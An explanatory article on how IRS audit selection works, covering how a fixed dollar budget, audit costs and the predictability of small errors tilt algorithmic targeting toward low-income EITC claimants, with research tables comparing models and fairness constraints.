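# How the cost of checking and the data at hand decide whom automated enforcement targets

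## How does a tax agency decide whom to audit?

A tax audit checks whether a person reported the right amount of tax. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) receives about 160 million individual returns a year and audits well under one percent of them. Software now does much of the choosing, which is called audit selection. Many other agencies and companies also have more cases than staff and use computers to rank them. Tax audits are unusually useful for studying this kind of selection because the IRS also audits a small number of returns at random. Researchers can therefore compare the people the agency picks with the people who owe more tax than they reported.

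*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used IRS records for 2010 to 2014 to compare the people who understated their tax with the people the IRS chose to audit. In random audits, the share of people who had understated their tax by more than $200 rose with income, and the average understatement was largest in the top tenth. The IRS's ordinary audits did not follow this pattern. In 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than every other income group up to $1 million, except people close to $1 million. After 2010, it audited people in the second to fourth tenths, with incomes of roughly $6,700 to $26,000, at a higher rate than any tenth above them.

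The IRS does still audit the rich. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Trends of IRS Audit Rates and Results for Individual Taxpayers by Income* (2022) that audit rates generally rise with income when incomes are grouped into wide bands. The exception is people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers made through the tax return. The *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* shows that the pattern continued for 2021 returns. The audit rate is 0.5% for incomes under $25,000, 0.2% in every band from $25,000 to $500,000, and 6.6% at $10 million or more, compared with 0.7% for returns that claim the EITC.

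"Income" in these figures means reported income, and some people who report low incomes are not poor. GAO's *IRS Should Take Steps to Ensure Continued Improvement in Estimates* (2024) found that of about 1.9 million taxpayers who reported losses or no income, 37% moved into a higher income category after an examiner reviewed their returns. This can't explain the mismatch, because Black and colleagues sorted both random and ordinary audits by reported income.

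### The path of one return

A hypothetical warehouse worker earns $22,000, has two children at home, and claims the EITC. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax owed, the government pays out the difference. Its size depends on earnings and the number of children. In 2014 the maximum ranged from $496 for a worker without children to $6,143 for one with three or more, so whether a child qualifies can change the credit by thousands of dollars.

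To count toward the earned income tax credit (EITC), a child must be related to the claimant in one of several listed ways (as a son or daughter, stepchild, grandchild, sibling, niece or nephew), be under 19, or under 24 if a full-time student, and have lived with the claimant for more than half the year. If two adults both qualify to claim the child, tie-breaker rules decide who has priority. Families with shared custody, or with a grandmother who does most of the care, can easily get these rules wrong, and the IRS has trouble checking their claims. The IRS estimated that 23.5% of EITC payments in fiscal 2020 were improper, and it attributed 91% of that sum to an inability to authenticate eligibility. This means the IRS could not confirm that those families qualified, which does not establish that they were ineligible.

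Employers, banks and others send the IRS their own records of wages and other items, which the agency can check against a person's return. This is called third-party reporting. The IRS received 4.5 billion such records in fiscal 2025. A computer matches them to returns, and the IRS contacts the taxpayer when the numbers disagree. It closed 987,460 of these matching cases that year, about twice the number of audits, according to its *Compliance presence* page. Arithmetic mistakes go through another channel. As Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, the IRS uses channels other than audits to handle many returns with "smoking gun" evidence of an error. Audits deal mostly with questions the records don't settle.

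Matching also changes what people report. According to IRS estimates that GAO cites in its 2024 report, taxpayers misreport about 1% of income subject to substantial third-party reporting, such as a warehouse worker's wages, and about 55% of income subject to little or none, such as a self-employed plumber's earnings.

The IRS next scores the returns. It keeps the details confidential because a taxpayer who knew them could tailor a return to get a low score. Black and colleagues report that the IRS has used classification models since the 1970s, historically a simple statistical method that separates likely misreporters from unlikely ones. The IRS tells taxpayers that it compares each return with "norms" for similar returns, and that it may also pick someone because a business partner is under audit. It also finds cases through fixed rules and tips from informants. In some audit programs,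 the IRS ranks returns by a score that covers everything that might be wrong with them, and an examiner then reads the top ones and decides which items to pursue.

The warehouse worker's return probably goes through a program called the Dependent Database, which selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited for 2014. The program combines rules with risk scores, using the return itself and birth, custody and prison records. No human examiner reviews the selection.

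A high risk score does not by itself lead to an audit, because staff and money limit how many audits the IRS can do. According to a 2019 explanation by the agency, risk scores marked about 6.4 million returns in fiscal 2017 as possibly wrong on the earned income tax credit (EITC). The agency planned for about 300,000 EITC audits a year, or roughly one for every twenty flagged returns.

### A letter or a visit

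If the worker's return is among those selected, the IRS starts a correspondence audit, which is done by mail and usually covers one or two items. It holds back the EITC part of the refund and asks for proof, such as birth certificates, or school or medical records showing that the child lived at the worker's address. The IRS estimated that each audit costs it about $150. The employees who do this work need no accounting skills, and each audit takes them little time, with estimates ranging from an average of 1.6 hours per EITC audit in GAO's 2022 figures to five hours in the IRS's own account.

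The plumber would more likely meet an examiner in person. An office audit is an interview at an IRS office about matters such as business deductions or rental income. For a field audit, a highly trained examiner comes to the home or business and goes through the books. In fiscal 2019, office audits took an average of 11 hours and field audits 41, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS that speaks for taxpayers. Audits of returns with incomes of $10 million or more took between 61 and 251 hours. In fiscal 2025, the IRS conducted 81% of its audits by mail, which led to $7.7 billion in recommended additional tax, and 19% in the field, which led to $19.1 billion.

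If nobody answers the letter, the IRS does not make a second contact, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. It disallows the item and issues a notice of deficiency, which gives the taxpayer 90 days to petition the US Tax Court. If the taxpayer doesn't petition, the IRS can assess and collect the money. If the audit began before the refund went out, the family never receives the credit. Software can carry such a case from opening to closing without any examiner looking at it.

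Almost 38% of the nearly 260,000 EITC audits closed in fiscal 2022 ended with no response from the taxpayer, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *EITC Audits*. Another 25% ended in default, meaning that the taxpayer took part but neither agreed nor appealed, and about 18% ended with no change to the return. Only 3% of the taxpayers had professional representation, and 1,223 went to the Tax Court. The head of the service suspects that confusion over notices and documents, and not only ineligibility, explains many of the nonresponses. GAO says it is unclear what these audits would have found if the taxpayers had received the letter and answered it properly. Some of the errors recorded in mail audits are therefore cases in which the taxpayer did not reply.

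### Why the IRS also audits at random

Nearly all audits are operational audits, which an agency opens because a rule, score or tip picked the return. Their results are a poor guide to who breaks the rules, because the agency learns the truth only about the returns it chose to check. This problem is called selective labels. If an agency audited only claims for children, its files would contain many errors about children and no cases of unreported cash, however much cash was going unreported. A model trained on those files would then direct the agency back to the same families.

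Random research audits avoid this problem. Under its National Research Program, the IRS draws a random sample of returns, oversampling some types and weighting the results to match the population, and examines each return nearly line by line. It audited 71,878 returns this way between 2010 and 2014. These audits reveal errors among people whom no score would have picked and show how many high-scoring people had done nothing wrong. Researchers needed them to establish the mismatch by income.

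Random audits are expensive, and the IRS now does fewer of them. GAO reported in 2024 that the IRS expected to sample about 4,000 returns a year from then on. The IRS still based its estimate of unpaid tax for 2022 largely on audits of 2014 to 2016 returns.

Random audits also miss some underreporting. The IRS scales up the results to estimate what its best examiner would have caught, which raises estimated underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. That adjustment could be too large or too small. In a pilot on returns with incomes above $30 million, specialists in the very wealthy generally flagged different issues than the regular research examiners did. Earlier work that Black and colleagues cite also found that random audits miss evasion at high incomes. So the true mismatch is probably larger than the one in the data.

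### What counts as a good selection

The random audits supply, for each return in the sample, a misreport amount: the tax a person truly owes minus the tax reported. Black and colleagues write the selection problem with it. Let $\delta_i$ be the misreport amount of taxpayer $i$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the agency audits that person and 0 if not. The task is to

$$\max_a \sum_i a_i\,\delta_i$$

while keeping the number of audits within a fixed share of all returns. In their simulations the share was 0.644%, the average for 2010 to 2014. A real agency can't solve this directly, because it doesn't see $\delta_i$ until after the audit, and has to put a prediction in its place. An imaginary selector that does see every misreport amount is an oracle. Given one audit and three returns short by $0, $500 and $9,000, the oracle takes the $9,000 return. No agency could match it, but it shows where the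 money is, and in these data its selections become more frequent as income rises.

Whom a formula selects for audit depends on its selection objective, the quantity it is built to find. Suppose one return has a 95% chance of a $300 error and another has a 40% chance of a $20,000 error. The expected error is $285 on the first and $8,000 on the second. A system built to find any error picks the first return, while one built to find unpaid tax picks the second. A third system might count only wrongly claimed credits and ignore unreported income. That objective is close to the stated aim of the IRS's main program for EITC audits, and Elzayn and colleagues attribute much of the racial gap in audit rates among EITC claimants to it.

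Agencies often judge a system by its no-change rate, the share of audits that find nothing substantial to correct. A low rate spares honest people trouble, but it is a weaker measure of skill in choosing whom to audit. Based on counts in the IRS data book, about 15% of closed audits of 2021 returns ended without change for incomes under $25,000, compared with 43% for incomes of $10 million or more. IRS officials told GAO that third-party records let them screen out compliant low earners beforehand, whereas they sometimes have to audit a rich taxpayer just to get the information. That explanation is reasonable, but an unanswered audit letter also counts as a change, and low earners leave more letters unanswered, which lowers their no-change rate.

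Vertical equity is a fairness principle that calls for treating people in different circumstances, such as different incomes, in appropriately different ways. For example, an agency might audit high earners more often if they misreport more often and by larger sums. The principle doesn't specify which differences in treatment are appropriate. Black and colleagues consider audit rates that track the rate of misreporting, rates that track the oracle, and rates that never fall as income rises. For these years, all three favor more audits of people with the highest incomes. They don't claim to have found the ideal rate, which would also depend on how far audits deter cheating at each income level and how an audit affects the person audited. A frozen refund can hurt a poor family more than a longer audit hurts a rich one.

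### Records, predictability and cost

The available data are one of three influences that can pull audits away from the places where most tax is missing. Good records can spare people an audit as well as prompt one. Wage reporting works so well that little remains to audit, while cash income leaves almost no records from which to start. Claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) fall in between, because a custody file can raise enough doubt about where a child lived to justify sending a letter, without settling the question.

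Audit selection also depends on which errors are easy to predict. A model can learn small errors that recur on similar returns more easily than large errors scattered among dissimilar ones. Predictability is separate from the amount of data, since an agency may have extensive records on a wealthy taxpayer but little evidence of whether the tax is right.

The last factor is the cost of a check. An agency with a fixed budget can send many letters at $150 each for the price of a few field audits. It can't easily shift staff from letters to field audits, because the employees who handle letters aren't trained for complex returns, and a new field examiner needs two or three years to learn.

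Policy also affects who gets audited. The high EITC audit rate goes back to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration preserved the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement. For the warehouse worker's return, all these factors push in the same direction, so counting who received letters can't show which ones mattered. Researchers can use the random audits to find out. They can take the same sample of returns, for which examiners have established the true errors as far as they could, and change the model, the objective or the budget one at a time to see who gets picked.

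## Why does a fixed money budget send audits to the cheapest cases?

So far the limit on the agency has been a number of audits. Every audit used up one place, whether it took an examiner an hour or a month, so the best plan was to sort returns by how much tax was probably missing and start at the top. Real agencies get a budget in dollars. Write $r_i$ for the sum the agency expects to recover from return $i$, which in practice is a model's prediction of the misreport amount, and $c_i$ for the cost of auditing it. With a budget of $B$, and with $a_i$ again 1 for an audited return and 0 for any other, the agency solves

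$$\max_a \sum_i a_i r_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_i c_i \le B.$$

When the budget fixes the money spent rather than the number of audits, the best selection can change completely, even though the goal and the taxpayers are the same. A $1,000 audit now displaces forty $25 audits instead of one.

### Ranking by return on cost

This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable load. The budget is the bag's capacity, the cost of an audit is its weight, and the expected recovery is its value. If the hiker can take part of an item, the problem is a "fractional" knapsack, and George Dantzig published a simple solution in 1957. The hiker sorts the items by value per unit of weight and packs them, starting with the highest ratio, until the bag is full. For audits, that ratio is $r_i/c_i$, the return on cost.

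Suppose an agency spends money on a case that returns $10 per dollar and leaves out one that returns $16. Moving a dollar from the first to the second gains $6 without changing total spending. The agency can keep gaining from such swaps until every case it has chosen returns at least as much per dollar as every case it has left out.

An agency can't audit a fraction of a return, but with thousands of cases this hardly matters. Cerulli (2026) proves in *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* that the total loss from having to take whole cases stays bounded as the number of cases grows, so the loss per case shrinks towards zero.

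The agency also has to choose before it knows what an audit will cost or recover. Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs*, prove that it should then rank cases by expected recovery divided by expected cost, rather than by the average of the individual ratios. Suppose a type of field audit always recovers $10,000 but costs $500 half the time and $1,500 the other half. The individual ratios are 20 and 6.7, which average about 13. But the average cost is $1,000, so the agency recovers an average of $10 per dollar spent.

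The same reasoning applies outside tax. Kalashnov and colleagues give the example of a hospital with too few intensive care beds. One type of patient gains 10 percentage points in the chance of survival but stays 20 days, and another gains 5 points and stays 5 days. Choosing patients by benefit alone fills the beds with the first type and saves half a life a day per 100 beds, while filling them with the second type saves one life a day.

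### A price for each budget dollar

There is another way to write the same solution, and it makes the effect of the budget easier to see. Imagine that the agency charges every audit a price $\lambda$ for each budget dollar it uses. The total to maximize is then

$$\sum_i a_i\,(r_i - \lambda c_i) + \lambda B.$$

The last term doesn't depend on whom the agency audits, so it can decide each return separately. It audits return $i$ if

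$$r_i > \lambda c_i,$$

that is, if the expected recovery exceeds $\lambda$ times the cost. Cerulli derives this rule for public programs in general, such as job training. The agency sets $\lambda$ at the level where the chosen audits cost exactly $B$.

To check that nothing affordable does better, call the rule's selection $a^*$ and take any other selection $a'$ that costs no more than $B$. The rule picks every return for which $r_i - \lambda c_i$ is positive, so $a'$ can't have a larger sum of those differences. Rearranging gives

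$$\sum_i a'_i r_i \;\le\; \sum_i a^*_i r_i - \lambda\Big(B - \sum_i a'_i c_i\Big) \;\le\; \sum_i a^*_i r_i.$$

$\lambda$ is the revenue the last budget dollar brings in. If $\lambda$ is 12, a $25 letter has to recover more than $300 to be worth sending, and a $1,000 field audit has to recover more than $12,000.

With a larger budget the agency works further down its list, where each case returns less per dollar than the ones above it, so $\lambda$ falls. Kalashnov and colleagues point out that extra money adds cases without displacing any already chosen. Because the list is ranked by return per dollar, the added cases need not be expensive, though in tax they often are. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2012) found that correspondence audits opened in 2007 and 2008 brought in about $7 per dollar of cost, compared with $1.80 for field audits. Field audits therefore make up much of the list below the cutoff,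 and a shrinking budget drops them first. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) report that the IRS did over 80% of its audits in person in the 1990s and about 85% by mail in 2023, and they think cost pressure under tight budgets was probably part of the reason.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2024), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, assumes a falling $\lambda$. It expects the IRS to do its most productive enforcement first and to cut the least productive first. It estimates that taking back $5 billion of IRS funding would lose $5.2 billion in revenue by 2034, taking back $20 billion would lose $44 billion, and taking back $35 billion would lose $89 billion. The first $5 billion cut therefore loses about $1 of revenue per dollar, and the last $15 billion loses about $3 per dollar. These forecasts depend on CBO's assumption about how the IRS behaves, and some of the gap reflects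 timing, because the smallest cut falls on spending in 2031 and part of the revenue from that spending would arrive after 2034.

Nobody can look up $\lambda$ for the IRS. When GAO compared average returns across types of audit, the IRS correctly replied that net revenue is highest when the *last* dollar spent on each activity brings in the same amount, which follows from the rule above. Letters that return $7 on average might return only $2 at the margin. But GAO found that the IRS did not identify which cases were its marginal ones, so it did not have the number needed to apply the rule.

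### Four hundred letters or ten visits

Which audits an agency picks depends heavily on the type of limit it faces. Suppose a letter costs $25 and recovers $400, and a field audit costs $1,000 and recovers $10,000.

If the agency is limited to ten audits, it should do ten field audits, because they recover $100,000 and ten letters would recover $4,000. If it is instead limited to spending $10,000, it can still afford the ten field audits, but the same money pays for 400 letters, which recover $160,000. A letter returns $16 per dollar spent, and a field audit returns $10. The change in the type of limit makes the agency switch entirely from field audits to letters, even though taxpayers' behavior hasn't changed.

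This assumes that 400 worthwhile letter cases exist. If there are only 200, they cost $5,000, and the other $5,000 pays for five field audits. In that case $\lambda$ is 10, the return on the field audits.

Suppose that 40% of the money recovered by letter was not in fact owed, because some families had a right to their credit but never saw the letter or couldn't get a school to confirm an address in time. Each letter then truly recovers $240, a return of 9.6 times its cost, and the 400 letters recover $96,000, less than the ten field audits. Field audits give the better return once the share not owed passes 37.5%. But the agency's accounts would still record $400 per letter, so a system that ranked cases on those accounts would keep selecting letters.

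Even this correction is generous to the letters, because it treats money wrongly taken from a family as worth nothing when it is really a harm. If the agency subtracted each wrongly taken dollar as a loss, a letter would be worth $80 and its return on cost would fall to 3.2. (The 40% is invented. It is not the share of EITC audits that end without a response, since some of the people who don't reply have no right to the credit.)

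A target for the number of audits would shift money back toward cheap cases. Cerulli adds a minimum number of cases to the problem, and the rule becomes to audit if $r_i + \nu > \lambda c_i$, where $\nu$ is the value of getting one case closer to the target. This bonus is the same for every case, so it is much larger relative to the cost of a $25 letter than to that of a $1,000 field audit. Under the corrected figures, letters are the worse investment, and the agency would spend its $10,000 on ten field audits. If it must complete at least 200 audits, the best plan becomes 200 letters and five field audits, which puts half of the money back into letters. Agencies that have to report how many people they checked therefore have a reason to choose cheap checks even when those checks recover less.

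### The same experiment with IRS data

Black and colleagues tried a dollar budget on the random research audits. To estimate what an audit costs, they multiplied examiners' recorded hours on operational audits by the hourly pay for each examiner's grade. They then averaged these costs within groups of returns that shared an income tenth and an IRS code that roughly reflects which forms a person filed. By this estimate, audits cost the IRS an average of $125 million a year from 2010 to 2014, which they used as the budget. An audit in the top income tenth cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind.

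They tested the budget with several prediction models. One was a simple classifier, similar to the IRS's historical method, that estimates the chance that a return contains an error. Another was a random forest, a more flexible model that combines many decision trees, which they used once to predict the chance of an error and once to predict its size. The oracle was the benchmark. For each, they compared a "naive" selection, which spends the budget without weighing recovery against cost, with one that ranks returns by the prediction divided by the cost.

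| Selector | Revenue, naive | No-change rate, naive | Revenue, ranked by return on cost | No-change rate, ranked by return on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | $2.3 billion | 22% | $18.8 billion | 33% |
| Flexible classifier | $3.7 billion | 4% | $19.0 billion | 29% |
| Flexible model of error size | $2.2 billion | 30% | $21.1 billion | 35% |
| Oracle | $12.0 billion | 0% | $41.0 billion | 0% |

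With each of the three models, ranking cases by return on cost increased revenue at least fivefold and put nearly all of the audits on lower-income taxpayers.

The models agreed because of the gap in audit costs. A classifier might give one return a 90% chance of error and another a 30% chance, a threefold difference. Costs differ by a factor of up to 41, so when each prediction is divided by the cost of the audit, the cheapest audits mostly rank first. Predicted dollar amounts vary more than predicted chances, but if a return in the cheapest group has an expected error of $1,000, a return that costs 41 times as much to audit still needs an expected error of $41,000 to rank equally. The choice of model matters a great deal when the limit is a number of audits, but under a fixed money budget the best model raised only 12% more than the worst.

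Under the naive selection, the model that predicts the size of the error did worst. It selected high earners, whose audits are expensive, so the money soon ran out. When Black and colleagues capped the number of audits instead, that model raised $10.2 billion, over three times as much as the flexible classifier, but its audits cost $500 million, four times the budget. They conclude that a larger budget could bring in more net revenue and spread audits more fairly across incomes.

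The oracle must have audited more people under the $125 million budget than under the cap of 1.125 million audits. In the table, it recovered $29.4 billion under the cap, which is by definition the most that any selection of that size could recover, and $41.0 billion under the budget, when it ranked audits by return on cost. The other selectors probably also audited more people under the budget, and they were wrong more often, with the flexible classifier's no-change rate rising from 4% to 29%. A needless letter costs the agency so little that it barely affects the result, but the person who receives it still has to find the documents.

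Black and colleagues say these selections resemble the IRS's actual audits in 2014, and suggest that pressure to maximize net revenue may help explain the real pattern. The IRS has given much the same reason. In ProPublica's *IRS Now Audits Poor Americans at About the Same Rate*, its spokesman Dean Patterson called correspondence audits "the most efficient use of IRS' limited examination resources." But the resemblance is only partial, because the IRS audits people with very high incomes at high rates, which a ranking based purely on return on cost would not have done in this experiment. GAO also found in 2022 that IRS audits of the highest earners produced more recommended tax per hour than audits of the lowest earners, so the agency's real results don't show that the poor are the best investment.

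### Are the cheap cases really that cheap?

The costs in the experiment include only examiner time, not overhead or lawyers, and they omit the hours examiners spend on appeals. Spread over 1.125 million audits a year, $125 million comes to about $111 per audit, averaged across correspondence and field audits. That is less than the IRS's own figure of $150 for an EITC correspondence audit alone. GAO, which included training, supervision and other overhead, put the cost at $274 for a correspondence audit and $2,278 for a field audit.

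Missing overhead doesn't necessarily change the ranking. If it doubles the cost of every audit, all the returns on cost halve and the order stays the same. If it adds a fixed sum to each case, such as for opening a file and processing the mail, it lowers the return on cheap audits most. Adding $25 to every audit in the invented example lowers the letter's return from 16 to 8, but the field audit's only from 10 to about 9.8. Appeals and court cases probably have the opposite effect, because large disputes are more worth fighting. Using GAO's full costs, a field audit is about eight times as expensive as a letter. This is much less than 41, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because GAO's is a ratio of averages over all incomes and the other is an extreme.

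A more serious problem is that the recoveries come from research audits of nearly the whole return, while the costs come from ordinary audits, many of them done by letter. Suppose the warehouse worker also does cash jobs at weekends, and a research audit finds $1,500 of wrongly claimed credit and $900 of tax due on the cash. An audit by letter about where the child lived might recover the $1,500 but would probably never reach the $900. The experiment counts all $2,400 but only the cost of the letter audit. A top earner's ordinary audit is more often a broad field audit, so the mismatch there is likely smaller. Black and colleagues had a good reason not to use the costs of research audits, whose slower methods would have overstated the cost of ordinary enforcement, but no actual audit achieves the resulting ratio of recoveries to costs.

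The totals also look too high. When cases are ranked by return on cost, the three models bring in between $150 and $169 per dollar spent, compared with the $7 that GAO measured for real letters. GAO counted money collected, while the experiment counts the full error, and GAO also included overhead in its costs. Better targeting could explain some of the remaining gap. The dollar figures in the table are best used to compare selections, not to forecast what the IRS could raise.

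Averaging costs within groups may further exaggerate the advantage of the cheap cases. Within a cheap group, the ranking selects the returns with the largest predicted errors, which would probably take an examiner longer than the group's average. The experiment may also undervalue the expensive cases, because random audits miss some evasion by high-income taxpayers.

The IRS also may not work from a single budget. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the number of examiners with a given skill may be a tighter limit than dollars. If so, each kind of staff has its own $\lambda$. Letters then compete with other letters, and field audits with other field audits, so in the short run profitable letters cannot take work away from field examiners. Cost pressure would act more slowly, through hiring and replacement decisions. The experiment is therefore a better guide to where a tight budget pushes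 an agency over several years than to whom it will audit next year.

Audits of poorer people are cheap partly because the IRS chose to make them so. Black and colleagues stress that the agency checks low earners by letter and high earners in person, and that it treats a failure to reply as an admission. Complexity explains some of the difference, since GAO notes that only a field audit can settle certain issues. But the IRS also audits some people with incomes above $1 million by letter, and GAO found that those audits returned more per dollar than any other group. In the agency's own accounts, an unanswered letter lowers the cost of an audit because the case closes quickly, and it also counts as money recovered. In the experiment, where recoveries come from research audits, it lowers only the cost.

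A different procedure would change the ranking even if what each taxpayer owes stayed the same. In the invented example, the letter's advantage disappears if the agency spends another $15 per letter, perhaps on a second notice and a phone call before it disallows the credit.

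## Why do errors that are easy to predict attract more audits?

A selection system can drift toward people with modest incomes because auditing them is cheap, but it can also do so when the only limit is the number of audits. The agency still has to predict who owes money, and it can predict some errors much better than others.

Black and colleagues tested this on the roughly 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They trained and tuned models on three-quarters of the returns and kept the rest for testing. They counted a return as an error if it understated the tax by more than $200. Each model scored the test returns, and they selected the highest-scoring 0.644%, equivalent to 1.125 million audits a year in the full population.

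Some of the models were classifiers, which estimate the chance that a return contains an error. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the simple IRS-style method from the budget experiment, adds up the items on a return using fixed weights. The trees in the random forest sort returns by yes-or-no questions, so the forest can detect combinations of items that suggest an error. Gradient boosting also combines trees, but builds them one after another to correct earlier mistakes. The researchers then retrained the forest and the boosted trees as regression models to predict the misreport amount.

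| Model | What it predicts | Revenue | No-change rate | Overlap with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | Chance of an error | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | 9% |
| Random forest | Chance of an error | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | Chance of an error | $4.05 billion | 4.2% | 0% |
| Random forest | Amount of the error | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | 23% |
| Gradient boosting | Amount of the error | $10.20 billion | 20.0% | 22% |
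| Oracle | Knows the amount | $29.40 billion | 0% | 100% |

The overlap is the share of a model's audits that the oracle would also have chosen.

Only 3.5% of the random forest classifier's audits found nothing substantial, but it recovered about $2,700 per audit, compared with $5,400 for LDA, $9,100 for the forest that predicts amounts and $26,000 for the oracle. It selected nobody from the top fifth of earners. The boosted classifier put most of its audits in the fourth to eighth income deciles and very few above them. Under LDA, audit rates rose roughly with income.

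The LDA result makes it less likely that the IRS's older scoring models caused the heavy auditing of low earners in 2014. Black and colleagues suspect other policy and modeling choices, but they did not have the IRS's own models to check. The experiment does show that an agency could make the mismatch worse by replacing a crude classifier with a better one.

### Why a better classifier can pick worse cases

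A classifier ignores the size of an error, so it ranks a near-certain small error above a less likely large one. This can't be the whole explanation, because random audits find errors more often at high incomes, yet the ranking doesn't start with the rich. The ranking also depends on how well the model can tell people apart within an income group.

Suppose a tax agency has 100 low-income returns and 100 high-income returns, and can audit only ten. Ten of the low-income returns share a warning sign, such as a claim for a child whom other records place at another address, and each of the ten has a 98% chance of a $500 error. The other 90 are correct. Of the high-income returns, 40 contain a $50,000 error, but nothing on the returns distinguishes them from the other 60, so a classifier gives all 100 a 40% chance of error. It picks the ten low-income returns because they are the most likely to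 contain errors, and the audits recover about $4,900. The high-income group gets no audits, although it has about four times as many errors and ten audits there would recover about $200,000.

Now suppose a cruder model misses the pattern. It gives every low-income return the group's average chance of error, about 10%, and ranks the high-income returns first. It is wrong in six audits out of ten but recovers about forty times as much money. This plausibly explains why LDA recovered more revenue than the random forest. The small number of audits makes the problem worse, because an agency that audits one return in 155 uses only the very top of the ranking, which a few near-certain cases can fill.

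Black and colleagues also explain in general terms that when there is more uncertainty about high earners, a risk score can move audits to lower earners simply because their misreports are easier to predict. The regression results fit this explanation. The models that targeted large errors found nothing in at least a fifth of their audits and recovered only about a third as much money as the oracle. Much of the missing money is on returns that a model can't distinguish from honest ones. Black and colleagues see this as a reason to collect more third-party reports on high incomes, for instance from foreign banks, because changing the model can't make up for missing information.

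An agency could instead keep the classifier and set it to ignore small errors. When Black and colleagues tried this with the random forest, raising the threshold from $200 to $1,000 hardly changed who was selected, and a $5,000 threshold shifted audits even further toward low-income taxpayers. The selection moved almost entirely to high earners only when the threshold reached $10,000, where revenue was $10.1 billion, about the same as for regression. This may be because a wrongly claimed credit can exceed $5,000 (the maximum EITC in 2014 was $6,143) but seldom reaches $10,000, so the higher threshold excludes most of the predictable errors on low-income returns.

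The 64.1% no-change rate at the $10,000 threshold isn't comparable with the 23.3% for regression, because the paper defines the rate by the threshold in use. At this threshold, an audit that uncovers $9,000 would count as no change.

### Fairness rules compared with a new target

Computer scientists have standard rules to stop a model from treating groups unequally. Black and colleagues applied three of them to the random forest classifier, using income deciles as the groups, and added a fourth of their own.

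| Rule | What it requires | Revenue | No-change rate | Overlap with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | 0% |
| Demographic parity | The same audit rate in every income group | $2.75 billion | 8.0% | 8% |
| Equal true positive rates | The same chance of an audit for misreporters in every group | $0.69 billion | 12.4% | 4% |
| Equalized odds | As above, and also the same chance for compliant taxpayers in every group | $0.53 billion | 13.6% | 4% |
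| Monotonicity | Audit rates that never fall as income rises | $3.00 billion | 4.0% | 1% |

There was a good reason to expect equalized odds to help. Take two income groups of $n$ taxpayers each, with $m_1$ and $m_2$ misreporters. If audits reach a share $\beta$ of the misreporters and a share $\alpha$ of the compliant taxpayers in both groups, the number of audits in group $j$ is $A_j = \beta m_j + \alpha(n-m_j)$, and so

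$$A_2 - A_1 = (\beta-\alpha)(m_2-m_1).$$

If the agency audits misreporters at a higher rate than honest people, the group with more misreporters gets more audits. Misreporting rises with income, so audit rates should too.

In the experiment, equalized odds reduced the focus on low and middle incomes, but it cut revenue by 83%, to about $470 per audit, and still selected too few people with top incomes. The researchers trained these models on only 100,000 returns because the fairness software was so slow. The small sample does not explain the lost revenue, since an unconstrained forest trained on a sample of that size still recovered $3.19 billion.

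The rule falls short partly because the software enforces equality on average, across the model's predictions for everyone in the training data, whereas the audits go only to the top 0.644% of the ranking. The rule can therefore hold across the whole population and still fail at the top of the ranking. Audit rates remained unequal even under demographic parity, which requires only that they be equal.

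Black and colleagues instead imposed monotonicity as a condition on the final selection, which cost only $50 million but achieved little. The audit rate was the same in every income tenth from the fourth upward, which is the lowest rate for high earners that the rule allows. Within each tenth, the selection still consisted of the returns most likely to contain errors, regardless of the errors' size.

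None of these fairness rules gives the forest any information about amounts. Switching to regression does, and it more than tripled revenue while producing audit rates that rise almost steadily with income, without any rule about income. I think this is the most useful result in the paper for anyone designing such a system, because the unfairness and the lost revenue had the same cause. The classifier didn't predict amounts, and the fairness rules constrained its predictions without fixing that.

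With a no-change rate of 23.3%, regression would put about 262,000 people a year through an audit that found nothing substantial, compared with about 39,000 under the random forest classifier. Black and colleagues also leave open whether a system that targets large errors would still deter small ones. Regression's revenue advantage depends on the number of audits being fixed. When the money budget was fixed instead, the choice of model made little difference.

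### What random audits miss at the top

These comparisons treat the results of the random audits as the truth, but an audit reveals only what the examiner could find. Even the oracle has no information beyond those results.

Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, examined 105,167 random audits of returns for 2006 to 2013. They use "evasion" for honest mistakes as well as fraud. Through most of the income distribution, examiners found that people had left out 4% to 5% of their true income. In the top 0.01%, the figure was 0.6%. (Black and colleagues' finding that average errors are largest in the top tenth is compatible with this. They measured dollars, and 4% of $1 million is fifty times as much as 4% of $20,000. A whole tenth also hides what happens at its tip.)

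Ordinary audits suggest that the very rich are less compliant than random audits indicate. Between 2007 and 2013, the IRS audited about 17% of the top 0.01% each year and recommended an average of $967 million a year in additional tax. That would be 1.2% of the tax the group owed, even if everyone who wasn't audited had paid in full. The random audits put the figure for the whole group below 0.05%. Sampling error might explain the gap between 0.05% and 1.2%, but not the larger gap there would be if the unaudited 83% together hid at least as much tax as the audited 17%.

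The random audits missed some foreign accounts. After 2008, a US crackdown led tens of thousands of people to disclose accounts they had kept from the IRS. Guyton and colleagues looked for these people in the earlier random audits. After examiners began checking for foreign accounts, they audited 41 people who later reported an account in a tax haven for the first time, and flagged a foreign-account problem for fewer than five of them. This comparison is biased, because anyone an audit had already caught would not appear among the people who disclosed later. But nearly 7% of the top 0.01% do appear among them, far more than the random audits would imply.

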